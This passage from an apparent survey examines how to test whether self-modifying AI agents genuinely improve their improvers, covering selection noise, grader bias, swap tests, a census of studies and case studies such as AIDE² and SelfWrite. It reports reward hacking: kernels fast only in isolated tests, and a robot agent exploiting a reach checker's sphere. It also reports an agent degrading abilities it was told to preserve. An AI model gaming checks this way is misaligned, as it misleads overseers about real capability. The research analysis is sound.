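The survey found no physical study that ran this control in full. In one of its examples, a system called HARBOR used its accumulated experience to redesign the reward for stacking simulated cubes in 30 minutes instead of 4 hours. But the task was the same, and the study did not compare the result with frozen memory. The SelfSearch ablation without records resembles the proposed control but withholds the records for the whole run. It also scores the final agents on coding tasks, while the question is how well they improve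 other agents.

### When more memory makes an agent worse

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it can read 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) and each log takes 2,000, at most 100 logs fit. Beyond that, the harness has to select or shorten logs, as AIDE²'s final agent does with its summaries.

Shortening an agent's history helps only if it keeps the right information. *Memorilla* (2026) attached a separate memory to a frozen model that played text adventures. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, average success over three attempts was 18.6% when the model read the full history, 15.3% with the untrained memory and 24.2% with the trained memory. Training the memory changes weights outside the frozen model, so the system no longer learns only through text. *SelfMem* (2026) points out that a fixed summary may omit details that a later task needs. It therefore lets the agent organise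 its own notes and keeps the full transcript available for checking facts.

Agents can also rely on outdated memories. In some of the Hermes runs that Xue and colleagues examined, the user had corrected a fact, but in the next session the agent read the older note and gave the outdated answer. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) argues that an agent has to suppress outdated and unreliable content as well as preserve useful content, and that many systems don't track whether a memory is still useful.

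False lessons are harder to remove once they have led to new ones. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a kitchen drawer is always locked. It stops trying drawers, its new logs show it succeeding only with cupboards, and it later infers from these logs that drawers are useless. Deleting the original lesson doesn't help if the logs it influenced remain. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou call this error reproduction. They found correlations between faulty lessons and later ones, but these don't prove that one caused the other.

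Their remedy is to store the logs rather than lessons drawn from them. For each task, the agent retrieves a few relevant logs and either reads them directly or writes temporary guidance from them, which it discards after the task. They compared this with three ways of storing experience, using three models on benchmarks for household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds, average success on new tasks was as follows:

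| What the agent keeps | Success |
|---|---|
| Logs, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |
| Logs only | 53.5% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Logs and lessons | 49.3% |

An agent without any of these memories averaged 40.6%, so each kind of memory helped on average. But adding stored lessons to the logs made the result worse. The best method also learned when to write guidance and what kind, which may explain part of its lead. A narrower experiment varied only whether the agent kept the guidance after using it. Llama 4 Scout solved 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept the guidance. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the scores were 96.0% and 92.7%.

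Related experience can also hurt performance. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* cites a Minecraft study in which experience from similar tasks lowered an agent's success rate at making stone tools from 15% to 5%. So an agent doesn't necessarily learn more by remembering more, even if all its memories are accurate.

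## How to test whether the improver has become better

Most papers on self-modifying agents report a score that rises over the run. The rise could come from a better improver, but it could also come from a better harness, more useful notes or luck in the selection. In their audit of 114 studies, Chen and colleagues distinguish five claims that such papers make, each of which needs its own evidence.

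| Claim | What it means | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better product | The final system beats the first one | Scores of both on tasks that played no part in any selection, from an independent grader | A gain on the tasks that guided the run |
| Accumulation | Performance keeps rising from round to round | Scores of intermediate versions on a fixed set of such tasks | A test of the last version only |
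| Repeatability | Another run would also succeed | At least two full runs, each with an independent test at the end | Repeated tests of one final system |
| Improver gain | A later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test | A better final product, or an improver that can be edited |
| Compounding | The improver gains themselves grow | A series of swap tests, with the total cost | A few rounds of accelerating scores |

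A study can establish one of these claims without the others. A loop whose improver never changes can still produce a better product, keep producing better ones, and do so in every run. An improver can also get better while the scores stall because the remaining tasks are too hard.

### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Chen and colleagues start with a loop in which nothing improves. Every proposal is exactly as good as the starting agent, but each measured score includes some luck, and the loop keeps a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. The first proposal has an even chance of beating the starting agent. The second has to be the best of three scores, which happens one time in three, and proposal $i$ has to be the best of $i+1$. The expected number of acceptances after $N$ proposals is therefore

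$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{i+1}$$

If every proposal is worthless and one is accepted only when it beats the best score so far, luck will produce an average of 2.9 acceptances from 25 proposals, 4.2 from 99 and 6.5 from 1,000. Each acceptance raises the best score. If the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 points, 99 worthless proposals will produce an apparent gain of about 5 points on average. A fresh test of the final agent would show an average gain of zero.

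The effect also appears in practice. Chen and colleagues cite Athanor, a system for automated research on model training, whose builders re-evaluated 23 of its best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later scores.

Some real proposals are useful, so it matters how much harm the false acceptances do. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on a small problem. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that predicts what kind of forest covers a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used the same evaluation examples throughout. A separate set of 50,000 examples, which no selection rule used, showed which accepted changes had helped. The table covers 30 runs per rule with 2,000 evaluation examples.

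| Selection rule | Acceptances per run | False acceptances in all 30 runs | Real gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best score each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Keep a population of top scorers | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Choose parents as the DGM does | 6.4 | 34 | 3.89 |
| Split the allowed error evenly over all tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE, the rule Sun and colleagues propose | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

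Under the simplest rule, almost one acceptance in five was false, yet the final program was about as good as the one produced with REUSE. The evaluation examples overstated its gain by only 0.43 points. So the number of accepted changes is a poor measure of progress, but a run with many false acceptances can still produce a much better system. The starting program's large room for improvement helped, as did the 2,000 examples, which limited the effect of chance. Agent benchmarks often have far fewer tasks.

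REUSE prevents false acceptances by telling the improver only whether the loop accepted a change. The improver never sees scores or failed tasks from the evaluation set, so all it can learn about that set is the sequence of past decisions. Since one can count the possible sequences, one can also divide the allowed error among them. With one proposal per round, $p$ earlier acceptances can fall in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different patterns before round $t$, and the error that REUSE allows in that round is

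$$\delta = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of even one false acceptance in the whole run.

This guarantee is hard to meet. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a fourth acceptance in round 80 has to clear a threshold of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. The new agent would have to solve at least 38 tasks that the old one failed, even if it failed none that the old one solved. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, that is a gain of 19 points from one edit, while the DGM gained 30 points over its whole run on SWE-bench. A loop like the DGM would also have to get its failure logs from tasks other than those used for the test. For agents that are expensive to test, a separate test at the end is therefore more realistic than a guarantee for every step.

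### A judge with the same bias

Testing on new tasks removes the effect of lucky scores, but not a grader's systematic errors. Suppose the evaluator inside the loop overrates long answers. Selection will then favour agents that write long answers, and if the final grader also overrates them, the final test will show a gain even if the answers are only longer, not better.

Let $b$ be the amount by which the loop's evaluator overrates a system, and let the final grader share a fraction $\lambda$ of that bias. Chen and colleagues show that, on average,

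$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

For example, if the bias in favour of the agent grew by 10 points during the run and the final grader shares 60% of it, the final test overstates the gain by 6 points. With an unrelated grader, $\lambda$ is zero and the test does not overstate the gain. The formula assumes that the grader's remaining errors average out for whichever system the loop selects.

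A judge from another company doesn't guarantee a small $\lambda$. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same mistakes as the model's own judge in the self-play study, where that judge accepted more and more answers while accuracy stayed at 20%. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* evolves agents and evaluators together, and it included the system's own grader in the panel that scored the system's mathematical proofs. Without that grader on the panel, the evolved prover scored 4.03, about the same as a human-designed prover's 4.08.

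Physical measurements can also share a flaw. In a robotics project that ran for 123 rounds, every accepted change had passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never succeeded at the target task. The program that checked whether the arm had reached an object drew a sphere around the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on its surface.

### Why a single run can't isolate the improver

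Suppose researchers have solved both problems and can measure every gain correctly. They still can't tell from a run whether its improver got better, because the agent it works on has changed as well. Write $g(s, I)$ for the expected gain when improver $I$ works on agent $s$ with a fixed budget. A later improver $I'$ is better than $I$ at improving $s$ if

$$g(s, I') > g(s, I)$$

The improver and the agent it works on both change during a run, so a larger gain later in the run may come from the agent rather than from a better improver. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two agents, A and B, that both score zero. Any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8.

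| | Working on A | Working on B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier improver | 0.1 | 0.8 (not observed) |
| Later improver | 0.1 (not observed) | 0.8 |

Comparing improvers at moments when their agents had the same score isn't enough, because agents with equal scores can differ in how easy they are to improve. Agent A might be unable to do the task, while B gets the answers right but writes them in a format the evaluator can't read. If the run pairs the earlier improver with A and the later one with B, the later one seems better by 0.7, although the two are equally good.

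More runs don't help if each agent always comes with the same improver, because they only make the estimates for the same two cells more precise. Chen and colleagues prove that under this condition the data from any number of runs are equally consistent with an improver that got much better and one whose changes had no effect. The DGM is an extreme example, because its agent and improver are one program. Runs that happened to pair the same agent with different improvers would provide some of the missing information, but a loop that edits its improver only through its own accepted changes rarely produces such runs.

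In a swap test, researchers give an earlier and a later improver identical copies of one starting agent and the same budget. They then test the resulting agents on tasks that neither improver has used. For the DGM, the first agent and the best agent could each edit copies of the first agent's code. A later improver may do better with one starting agent and worse with another, so it is better to use several.

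### What a frozen-improver comparison shows

When the first agent did all the editing in a DGM experiment, the best agent reached 39% on SWE-bench, compared with 50% in the full run. This comparison is not a swap test. Both runs began with the same agent, but after a few rounds they had different archives, and their editors were working on different code.

The full run could score higher because an early edit led to code that was easy to improve, even if the later editors were no better than the first one on any given codebase. Conversely, if the improver gets better only in the last few rounds, the change comes too late to affect the final score, so the comparison would not show it.

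A frozen-improver comparison shows whether letting the improver change leads to better results over a run of that length. This may be the more useful finding for someone choosing which system to build. With equal budgets and enough repeat runs, a consistent lead for the system whose improver can change must come from allowing those changes, so it is also evidence against the view that they do nothing. But the comparison doesn't measure how good the later improver is, so we can't use it to predict how that improver would do if it started on a new task.

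To test for compounding, researchers would have to repeat the swap test with a series of improvers. Suppose four successive improvers add 4, 5, 6 and 7 points to the same starting agent with the same budget. Each is one point better than the last. If they instead add 4, 5, 7 and 11 points, the gap between successive improvers doubles each time, at least during the test.

### How often researchers run these tests

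Chen and colleagues searched a large preprint server for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract, up to 17 October 2026. They found 173 records, of which 114 described a working loop and some evaluation of it. The main figures cover the 90 studies that call their own loop recursive self-improvement.

| What the study reports | Share |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the tasks used for development | 81 of 90 (90%) |
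| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| A budget-matched comparison | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Independent tests of two or more full runs | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| A control with shuffled feedback, random acceptance or similar | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| A swap test with equal budgets, among studies that claim a better improver | 4 of 26 (15%) |

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 made some comparison. Three of these gave an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent but didn't state that the budgets were equal. Seven ran a frozen-improver comparison, and nine did something else, such as freezing an evaluator that normally changes. The proposed system did better in 22 of the 23 comparisons, which may partly reflect which results people choose to publish.

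Many studies record signs that their gains are smaller than they look. In 24 of the 114 studies, gains on the development tasks carried over to an independent test only partly or not at all. The Mendel Gödel Machine gained 42 points on the Polyglot tasks that guided its search, but only 10 and 13 points on two held-out benchmarks. A system for reading electrocardiograms gained 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points on outside benchmarks in three successive rounds, while the error on its feedback set fell from about 40% to 21%.

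The census also has weaknesses. An AI assistant read every paper and proposed all the codes. A human coder then coded a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's codes, and a third reader settled their 177 disagreements, siding with the human coder in 174. Outside this sample and the improver comparisons, no human checked the individual codes.

The assistant's errors were systematic. In the 22 studies from the final sample that call their own loop recursive self-improvement, only 45% tested on tasks unused for selection and 14% tested repeated runs. The 60% figure is therefore probably too high. The count of swap tests is more reliable because a separate coder who hadn't seen the earlier codes examined all the improver comparisons. But the two codings agreed on the type of comparison in only 81% of cases. With just 26 studies, the 95% interval for the share with a matched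 swap test is 6% to 34%.

The search also misses similar work that doesn't use the phrase, so Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known systems from another survey, 18 of which their search had not found. The papers on eight of these systems claimed a better improver, but only STOP compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point. The census records what the papers report, so a missing test doesn't show that the improver failed to get better.

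### AIDE²: seven acceptances from 99 proposals

In AIDE², a fixed agent rewrites a research agent. It is a good case for applying these standards because Srikanth and colleagues report tests for several of the claims. Each version of the research agent worked on a set of machine-learning, algorithm-design and harness-design tasks with a fixed amount of money. Each version was graded by its average score on hidden data from those tasks, and the loop kept a rewrite only if its grade beat the best so far.

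The main run took eight days. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two further runs, it accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call this a sustained trend of improvements.

The number of acceptances gives little support to that description. In Chen and colleagues' model, the loop would accept an average of 4.2 out of 99 worthless proposals. Acceptances in the model are independent, so their number has a standard deviation of about 1.9, and seven or more would occur in roughly 11% of runs. All three runs together had 13 acceptances, and the model predicts 12.6 if the two further runs also made 99 proposals each.

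The timing of the acceptances is slightly more favourable to AIDE². In the model, acceptances become rarer as the best score rises, and only about 2.2 should come after the tenth proposal. The main run had five after that point, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. This is only weak evidence, because anyone can pick a convenient dividing line after seeing the data.

The size of the gain is more informative than the count. Luck alone could produce a rise of 0.075 only if the grades had a standard deviation of about 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, but they don't describe a rejected proposal that scored 0.021 lower that way. The noise may therefore be too small to explain the whole gain, although these descriptions can't replace a measured standard deviation.

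The model also differs from the real run in several ways. Proposals that crashed got no grade, which slightly lowers the expected number of acceptances (to 3.9 if a quarter crashed). Several of the others were clearly worse than the agent they would have replaced (one early candidate scored 0.565, when the grade to beat was at least 0.703), and bad proposals rarely win by luck. Both facts make seven acceptances harder to explain by luck than the model suggests. All versions faced the same tasks, so they shared some of their luck, and that part cancels out when their grades are compared. If they shared all of it, worthless proposals would never win. On the other hand, each proposal was an edit of an agent that had already done well on these tasks, and an edit can inherit features that happen to suit those tasks. We can't say which of these effects is larger, so the model gives a reason not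 to judge improvement by the number of acceptances, but it can't show whether AIDE² worked.

### The held-out results

The better evidence comes from four benchmarks that had no influence on the run. Two are ALE-Bench and MLE-Bench. The third, FML-Bench, has 18 tasks in research codebases. In the fourth, WeatherBench 2, the agent has to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any of the selection tasks. The table gives average scores with one standard error. The last column shows the scores of a commercial research agent that the company Weco developed over two years.

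| Benchmark | First agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

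The final agent beats the first one on all four benchmarks. The difference is more than seven standard errors on ALE-Bench and more than three on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. WeatherBench 2 has only three runs per agent, but both evolved agents found nearly the same good solution every time, while the first agent found a comparable one at most once. The selection never used these tasks, so luck in the selection can't explain the results. They establish that the product is better, and the case for AIDE² depends almost entirely on them.

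It is less certain that improvements accumulate. The first five accepted changes brought clear gains on every benchmark, but the last two helped only on ALE-Bench. It is also unclear whether the results are repeatable, since all the held-out results come from the main run. The final agent is far ahead of the human-engineered agent on ALE-Bench, probably ahead on WeatherBench 2, and about level on the other two benchmarks.

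Srikanth and colleagues also checked whether the agents had learned to cheat. The agents had to speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The researchers then compared each kernel's speed in an isolated test with its speed when used to train a real model. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or lost over half its speedup there. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% at step 47 and 32% for the final agent. The human-engineered agent's rate was 39%.

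This is encouraging, because the run never rewarded this kind of honesty. But the rates come from 38 cases, so hacks fell from 21 to 12, and the lead over the human-engineered agent is three cases. An agent could also lower its rate by producing fewer kernels that are fast in isolation, since a slow kernel never counts as a hack.

### The ignition test

None of this shows that AIDE² has a better improver. In the main run, the human-engineered agent wrote every rewrite and never changed. The research agent improved, but it did not take part in improving itself.

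Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a swap test, which they call the ignition test. The improver was the evolved agent from step 47 in one arm and the human-engineered agent in the other. In both arms, the improver started by rewriting a copy of the step-47 agent, and each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved improver and 0.782 with the human-engineered one.

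The evolved improver reached its final level after about 20 steps and the other after about 40, which could mean that the evolved one works faster. Srikanth and colleagues rightly consider the test inconclusive on both speed and final performance. With three runs per arm, even if every run of one arm had beaten every run of the other, the one-sided p-value would still be 0.05. Both arms also finished close to the main run's 0.778, so there may have been little left to gain with these tasks and this model, in which case even a much better improver would hardly have stood out.

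A decisive test would require many long runs. Suppose the final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the true difference between arms is 0.005. Researchers would need about 63 runs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At the pace of the main run, each run would take about four days.

The test does show that an agent produced by the loop can take over the improver's job without an obvious loss. That is an achievement for AIDE², because the old improver took two years to engineer. For gains to compound, though, the new improver must be better than the old one.

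### Swap tests that favour the later improver

The clearest positive result in the audit comes from MetaRSI, which Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) present in *MetaRSI / RSI2*. The system has three operators. One turns the system's experience into training data, another edits its harness, and the third trains its weights. A scheduler decides the order in which to apply them and rewrites the rules each one uses to diagnose failures and propose changes. A higher-level policy revises how the scheduler makes these decisions. The same model is used for every role that needs one, so the ideas don't come from a stronger model.

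Chen and colleagues report a test that used two copies of one released version of the system. The original improver worked on one copy and the updated improver on the other, with the same budget and with sealed data. The original improver added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2, almost 50% more. Neither an easier starting state nor a larger budget can explain the difference.

This is the right experiment for testing the claim, and critics who hold that such systems never improve their improvers have to address it. But the result could vary if someone repeated the experiment, so a lead of 2.3 points from one starting system leaves room for doubt. MetaRSI is also an imperfect test of what a frozen model can do, because one of the three operators can change the model's weights, even though both copies began with the same ones.

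The other matched swap tests add less evidence. In Sivia, the original and learned updaters revised the same skill using the same findings, and the learned updater did better. In MASS, the later improver was a later generation of the model itself, so the comparison has little relevance to a frozen model. MASS also used one model as agent, evaluator and optimiser. Scores from model judges rose while results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat, as one would expect from a shared bias. STOP's rewritten improver helped with GPT-4 but not with weaker models.

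Hyperagents would now join this list because its newer transfer test uses the improver alone, though the later improver was compared only with a very poor original. SelfSearch would not qualify, because its ablations didn't compare improvers from the same starting point.

The positive results each compare two improvers at one point in a system's development, so they are not yet evidence of compounding. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also requires the better improver to revise itself, a step missing from most of these comparisons. For MetaRSI, researchers would have the better improver revise itself, then give the revised version another copy of the same released system to see whether it adds more than 7.2 points.

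## Whether changing the weights would settle the question

Unlike most systems in this dispute, MetaRSI can train its own model as well as rewrite its harness. Many people think that an agent with a frozen model only rearranges its tools, and that self-improvement becomes genuine once the model itself changes. STOP's language model stayed the same, so its builders didn't claim full recursive self-improvement. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) calls rewriting one's own weights "a necessary step toward recursive self-improvement".

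There are good reasons for this criterion. A better harness gets more out of the generator, while new weights can improve the generator itself, whatever the prompt. They may also raise the limit that a frozen model sets on what any harness can achieve. An agent with a frozen model also has to reread its lessons for every task, whereas Fan and colleagues point out that a lesson stored in the weights adds no computation to later answers.

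### Training is also a fixed procedure

In ordinary training, the next weights follow from the current ones by a rule such as

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $L$ measures the error on the training data, the gradient $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Billions of numbers may change, but people chose the rule, the measure and the data. A critic who called the DGM a search because a fixed procedure worked towards a fixed benchmark can therefore say the same about training. The objection has only moved down a level.

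A spam filter that retrains whenever its user marks a message changes its weights and gets better at recognising spam, but it doesn't get better at learning from the marks. Email filters were already doing this twenty years ago, so if changing the weights were enough for self-improvement, they would count as self-improving AI.

It isn't even always clear whether the weights have changed. Suppose a training run produces a small correction $BA$ to a weight matrix $W$. For any input $x$,

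$$(W + BA)\,x = Wx + BAx$$

so engineers can either add the correction to the matrix or keep it in a separate file that the harness loads alongside the original weights. Apart from rounding, the answers are the same. In the first case the model has changed, and in the second one could say that the model is frozen and the harness has a new file. A defender of the criterion can reply that the correction counts as weights wherever it is stored. That is reasonable, but then the defender has to explain why a change that acts inside the model's computation counts for more than one that acts through its prompt.

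### AlphaEvolve and the models behind it

AlphaEvolve is a program search system that uses Gemini models to write candidate programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. The system therefore helped train the models it runs on.

Making the kernel run 1.23 times as fast saves about 19% of its running time. If this shortened the whole training run by 1%, the kernel accounted for only about 5% of the run, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved no more than that. If AlphaEvolve cut the training time by another 1% in every round, halving it would take 69 rounds.

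The faster kernel also performs the same multiplication as before, but divides it up more efficiently. Engineers get the model they would have trained anyway, slightly sooner. AlphaEvolve's later proposals improve only if people use the saved computing time for something that makes the next Gemini better.

People also decide what the system works on. Users give AlphaEvolve a description of the problem and a simple starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions.

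A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, a job that had taken people months. But the update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it provides no evidence that the loop is speeding up.

### An agent that trains its own model

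*RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sets up a more closed loop. An agent starts as the model Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness and gets ten rounds of up to three hours each. It can rewrite its harness, put together training data and use a training service that it cannot modify. Each new version that the environment accepts carries out the next round.

In one run, the agent's goal was to use knowledge more accurately, but it didn't know which benchmark would measure this. It first changed its harness, and its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 82.0% to 85.0%. The changed agent then assembled 48 training examples and trained the model on them, and the score rose to 88.0%. Each gain was 15 of the 500 questions. A score near 85% on 500 questions has a standard error of up to 1.6 points, so either gain could be partly luck, but luck is a less likely explanation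 for the full six points.

In this run, unlike in AlphaEvolve, the agent that changed the weights was itself a product of an earlier change. We don't know whether its new harness made it better at changing the weights. To find out, Qu and colleagues would have had to let the original agent prepare training data for the same model. The retrained agent was due to act as the improver next, but it produced no further accepted version before the run ended.

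Most of the gain was also possible without changing the weights. In a parallel run, an outside improver based on GPT-5.6 Sol, with its own model and harness fixed, raised the score to 86.6% in 1.2 hours by editing only the agent's harness. Results also varied a lot between runs. When the agent was told to improve at SimpleQA itself and could ask for its score, it ended at 65.6%, far below its starting score.

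RSI-Env fits the usual description of a search less well than the DGM does. It accepts any version that is valid and runs, whatever its score, so no fixed benchmark selects the changes and the agent has to devise its own tests.

This freedom also let the agent weaken abilities it had been instructed to preserve. In the run that reached 88.0% on SimpleQA, the score on the science questions of GPQA Diamond fell from 65.2% to 53.0%. Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of feedback that keeps pace with the system one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. They call this the evaluation problem, and changing the weights does not remove it.

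### Models that write their own weight edits

In RSI-Env, the agent chooses the training data, but gradient descent still determines how much each weight changes. Two papers from November 2026 remove that step.

*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) presents SelfWrite, in which Qwen3.8-27B writes programs that change its own weights. In each generation, the model answers 500 new mathematics problems four times. It can then read its answers, inspect its weights and record its activations (the numbers its layers produce while it works), but none of its tools computes a gradient.

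The prompt suggests one typical edit. The model averages a layer's activations over the problems it got wrong, does the same for those it got right, and computes the direction from the second average to the first. It then weakens whatever the layer's output matrix $W$ writes in that direction:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{wrong}} - \bar a_{\text{right}}}{\lVert \bar a_{\text{wrong}} - \bar a_{\text{right}} \rVert}, \qquad W' = W - \alpha\, d\, d^{\top} W$$

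For example, if the direction is $(1, 0)$ and $\alpha$ is 0.5, a matrix that would have written $(3, 4)$ now writes $(1.5, 4)$. This helps if the direction is related to why the answers were wrong, which the model can't determine before testing the edit.

In each generation, eight separate sessions each produce one edit. A fixed procedure tests all eight edits on 500 hidden problems, called the gate set, and merges the one with the largest gain into the weights, provided there is a gain. Later sessions see how many hidden problems an edit fixed or broke, but never the problems themselves. The merged model writes the next generation's edits.

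Over five generations, the gains on the gate set were 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points. On 500 separate test problems, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000.

Picking the best of eight noisy scores favors lucky ones. If every edit were worthless, the model Chen and colleagues use for such loops would still predict an average of 2.1 successful generations out of five, and four or more about 7% of the time. The test problems provide better evidence because they were not used for selection, but Zhang and Li give no confidence interval for the gain on them.

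Of the systems described here, SelfWrite comes closest to a model that improves itself, because the model writes the edit and the edited model writes the next one. People still supply the toolkit, the suggestion in the prompt and the rule for accepting edits. Zhang and Li conclude that the editor improves together with the model, but they measured only how well the model solves mathematics problems. Later editors could also read the programs and results of all earlier generations, so even rising gains wouldn't have shown that the new weights made the model better at writing edits. A swap test could check this by having the original and the edited model each write edits for a copy of the original, with the same records and budget.

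Fan and colleagues report a larger gain. They gave Qwen3.5-27B its graded answers, access to its weights and hidden states, and a limited number of test runs. In the sessions with the best results, the researchers' software tested the model's chosen edit once on reserved problems, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions. The best of the three it submitted raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

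That edit increased a single setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, and more answers then finished within the token limit. The original model often got stuck, and in one case it repeated a sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. In a session with a shorter limit, 96% of the answers it finished were correct. So much of the gain probably comes from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics, and a harness that interrupts repetition might have achieved some of it without changing the weights.

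Fan and colleagues stress that the accuracy of the model in use "only rises" over the eight sessions, but every session starts from the original weights, so no edited model ever writes the next edit. The three submitted edits are separate attempts by the same improver, and three independent results would come in rising order by chance one time in six.

The quality of the model generating the edits matters here as much as it did for STOP. A model with 2 billion weights made no edit, one with 4 billion broke itself in every test and withdrew its edits, and one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The smaller models that made edits added random noise to their weights, while the largest measured a difference in its hidden states and edited its weights along that difference.

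In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise, which left a copy of the 27-billion-parameter model unable to solve anything. The undamaged model found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, along with those in 19 healthy matrices. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of new problems, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought it to 55.0%. Fan and colleagues compare the model to a physician treating their own illness, but the undamaged model was diagnosing and repairing a separate copy.

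### Two separate questions

Whether an agent's weights change is a separate question from whether the changed part makes the next change, and there are examples of every combination of answers.

| | The changed part does not make the next change | The changed part helps to make the next change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights frozen | AIDE²'s main run | DGM, Hyperagents |
| Weights changed | A spam filter, the sessions of Fan and colleagues | AlphaZero, RSI-Env, SelfWrite |

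In AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, a weight change can also change the improver. Its network guides a search for good moves and then learns from the games that this search produces. A better network improves the search, and the improved search produces better games to learn from. Genewein and colleagues note that AlphaZero reached superhuman play in this way while its underlying design stayed fixed. The spam filter doesn't have this advantage, because its user supplies everything it learns from.

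The right-hand column covers systems in which a change can affect later rounds, but doesn't necessarily improve them. A swap test supports the claim of improvement in Hyperagents, though its original improver was very poor. The weights changed in RSI-Env and SelfWrite, but neither has such a test.

A loop that trains a model every night on new data that people collect, using a method that never changes, could well produce a more capable system than Hyperagents after a year, since weights can absorb knowledge and skills that are hard to put into a harness. Hyperagents may have levelled off long before then, as it seemed to do on mathematics grading.

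But the dispute is about whether the system gets better at improving. By that standard, Hyperagents is closer to self-improvement, even with frozen weights, because the later improvers did better in its swap test. We would need similar evidence for the nightly loop. Such evidence might exist, because a network that has already learned a lot often needs fewer examples to learn something new. If the loop does get better at improving in this way, that would count in its favour, and the weight change would be the cause.

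A critic can still prefer the nightly loop for a different reason. If the worry is how capable AI systems will become, what matters is that changing the weights may eventually produce a more capable system, even if the rate of improvement never increases.

### The laboratory as a loop

At an AI company, both the weights and the method change. Each new model has new weights, and researchers revise the training code between models with help from existing models. Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvement through code and designs from improvement through data, such as one model's solutions that the next model trains on. Current models can contribute to both, and Genewein and colleagues think weak loops of this kind are arguably already under way.

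Anthropic says Claude was writing most of the company's merged code by May 2026. But in July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. The company also judged that the model did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration attributable to AI.

These statements are compatible because speeding up one part of the work doesn't shorten the rest, which is also why a much faster kernel hardly shortened Gemini's training. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a research project and models make that part five times as fast. The project then takes $0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68$ of its former time, so it runs about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make it about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace, models would also have to shorten other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for their results. Genewein and colleagues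 expect that even researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments.

Both of Anthropic's statements are self-reported, and outsiders can check only part of the evidence for such claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside evaluation of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, drew partly on an unpublished Anthropic document. That document included some results of the company's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

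The share of code that models write also can't show whether newer models produce better successors. To run a swap test, a company would have to give an older and a newer model the same project, staff and computing budget, then compare the models they produced. Each side of the test would need its own training run, which would be extremely expensive at full scale, but the company could start with small models.
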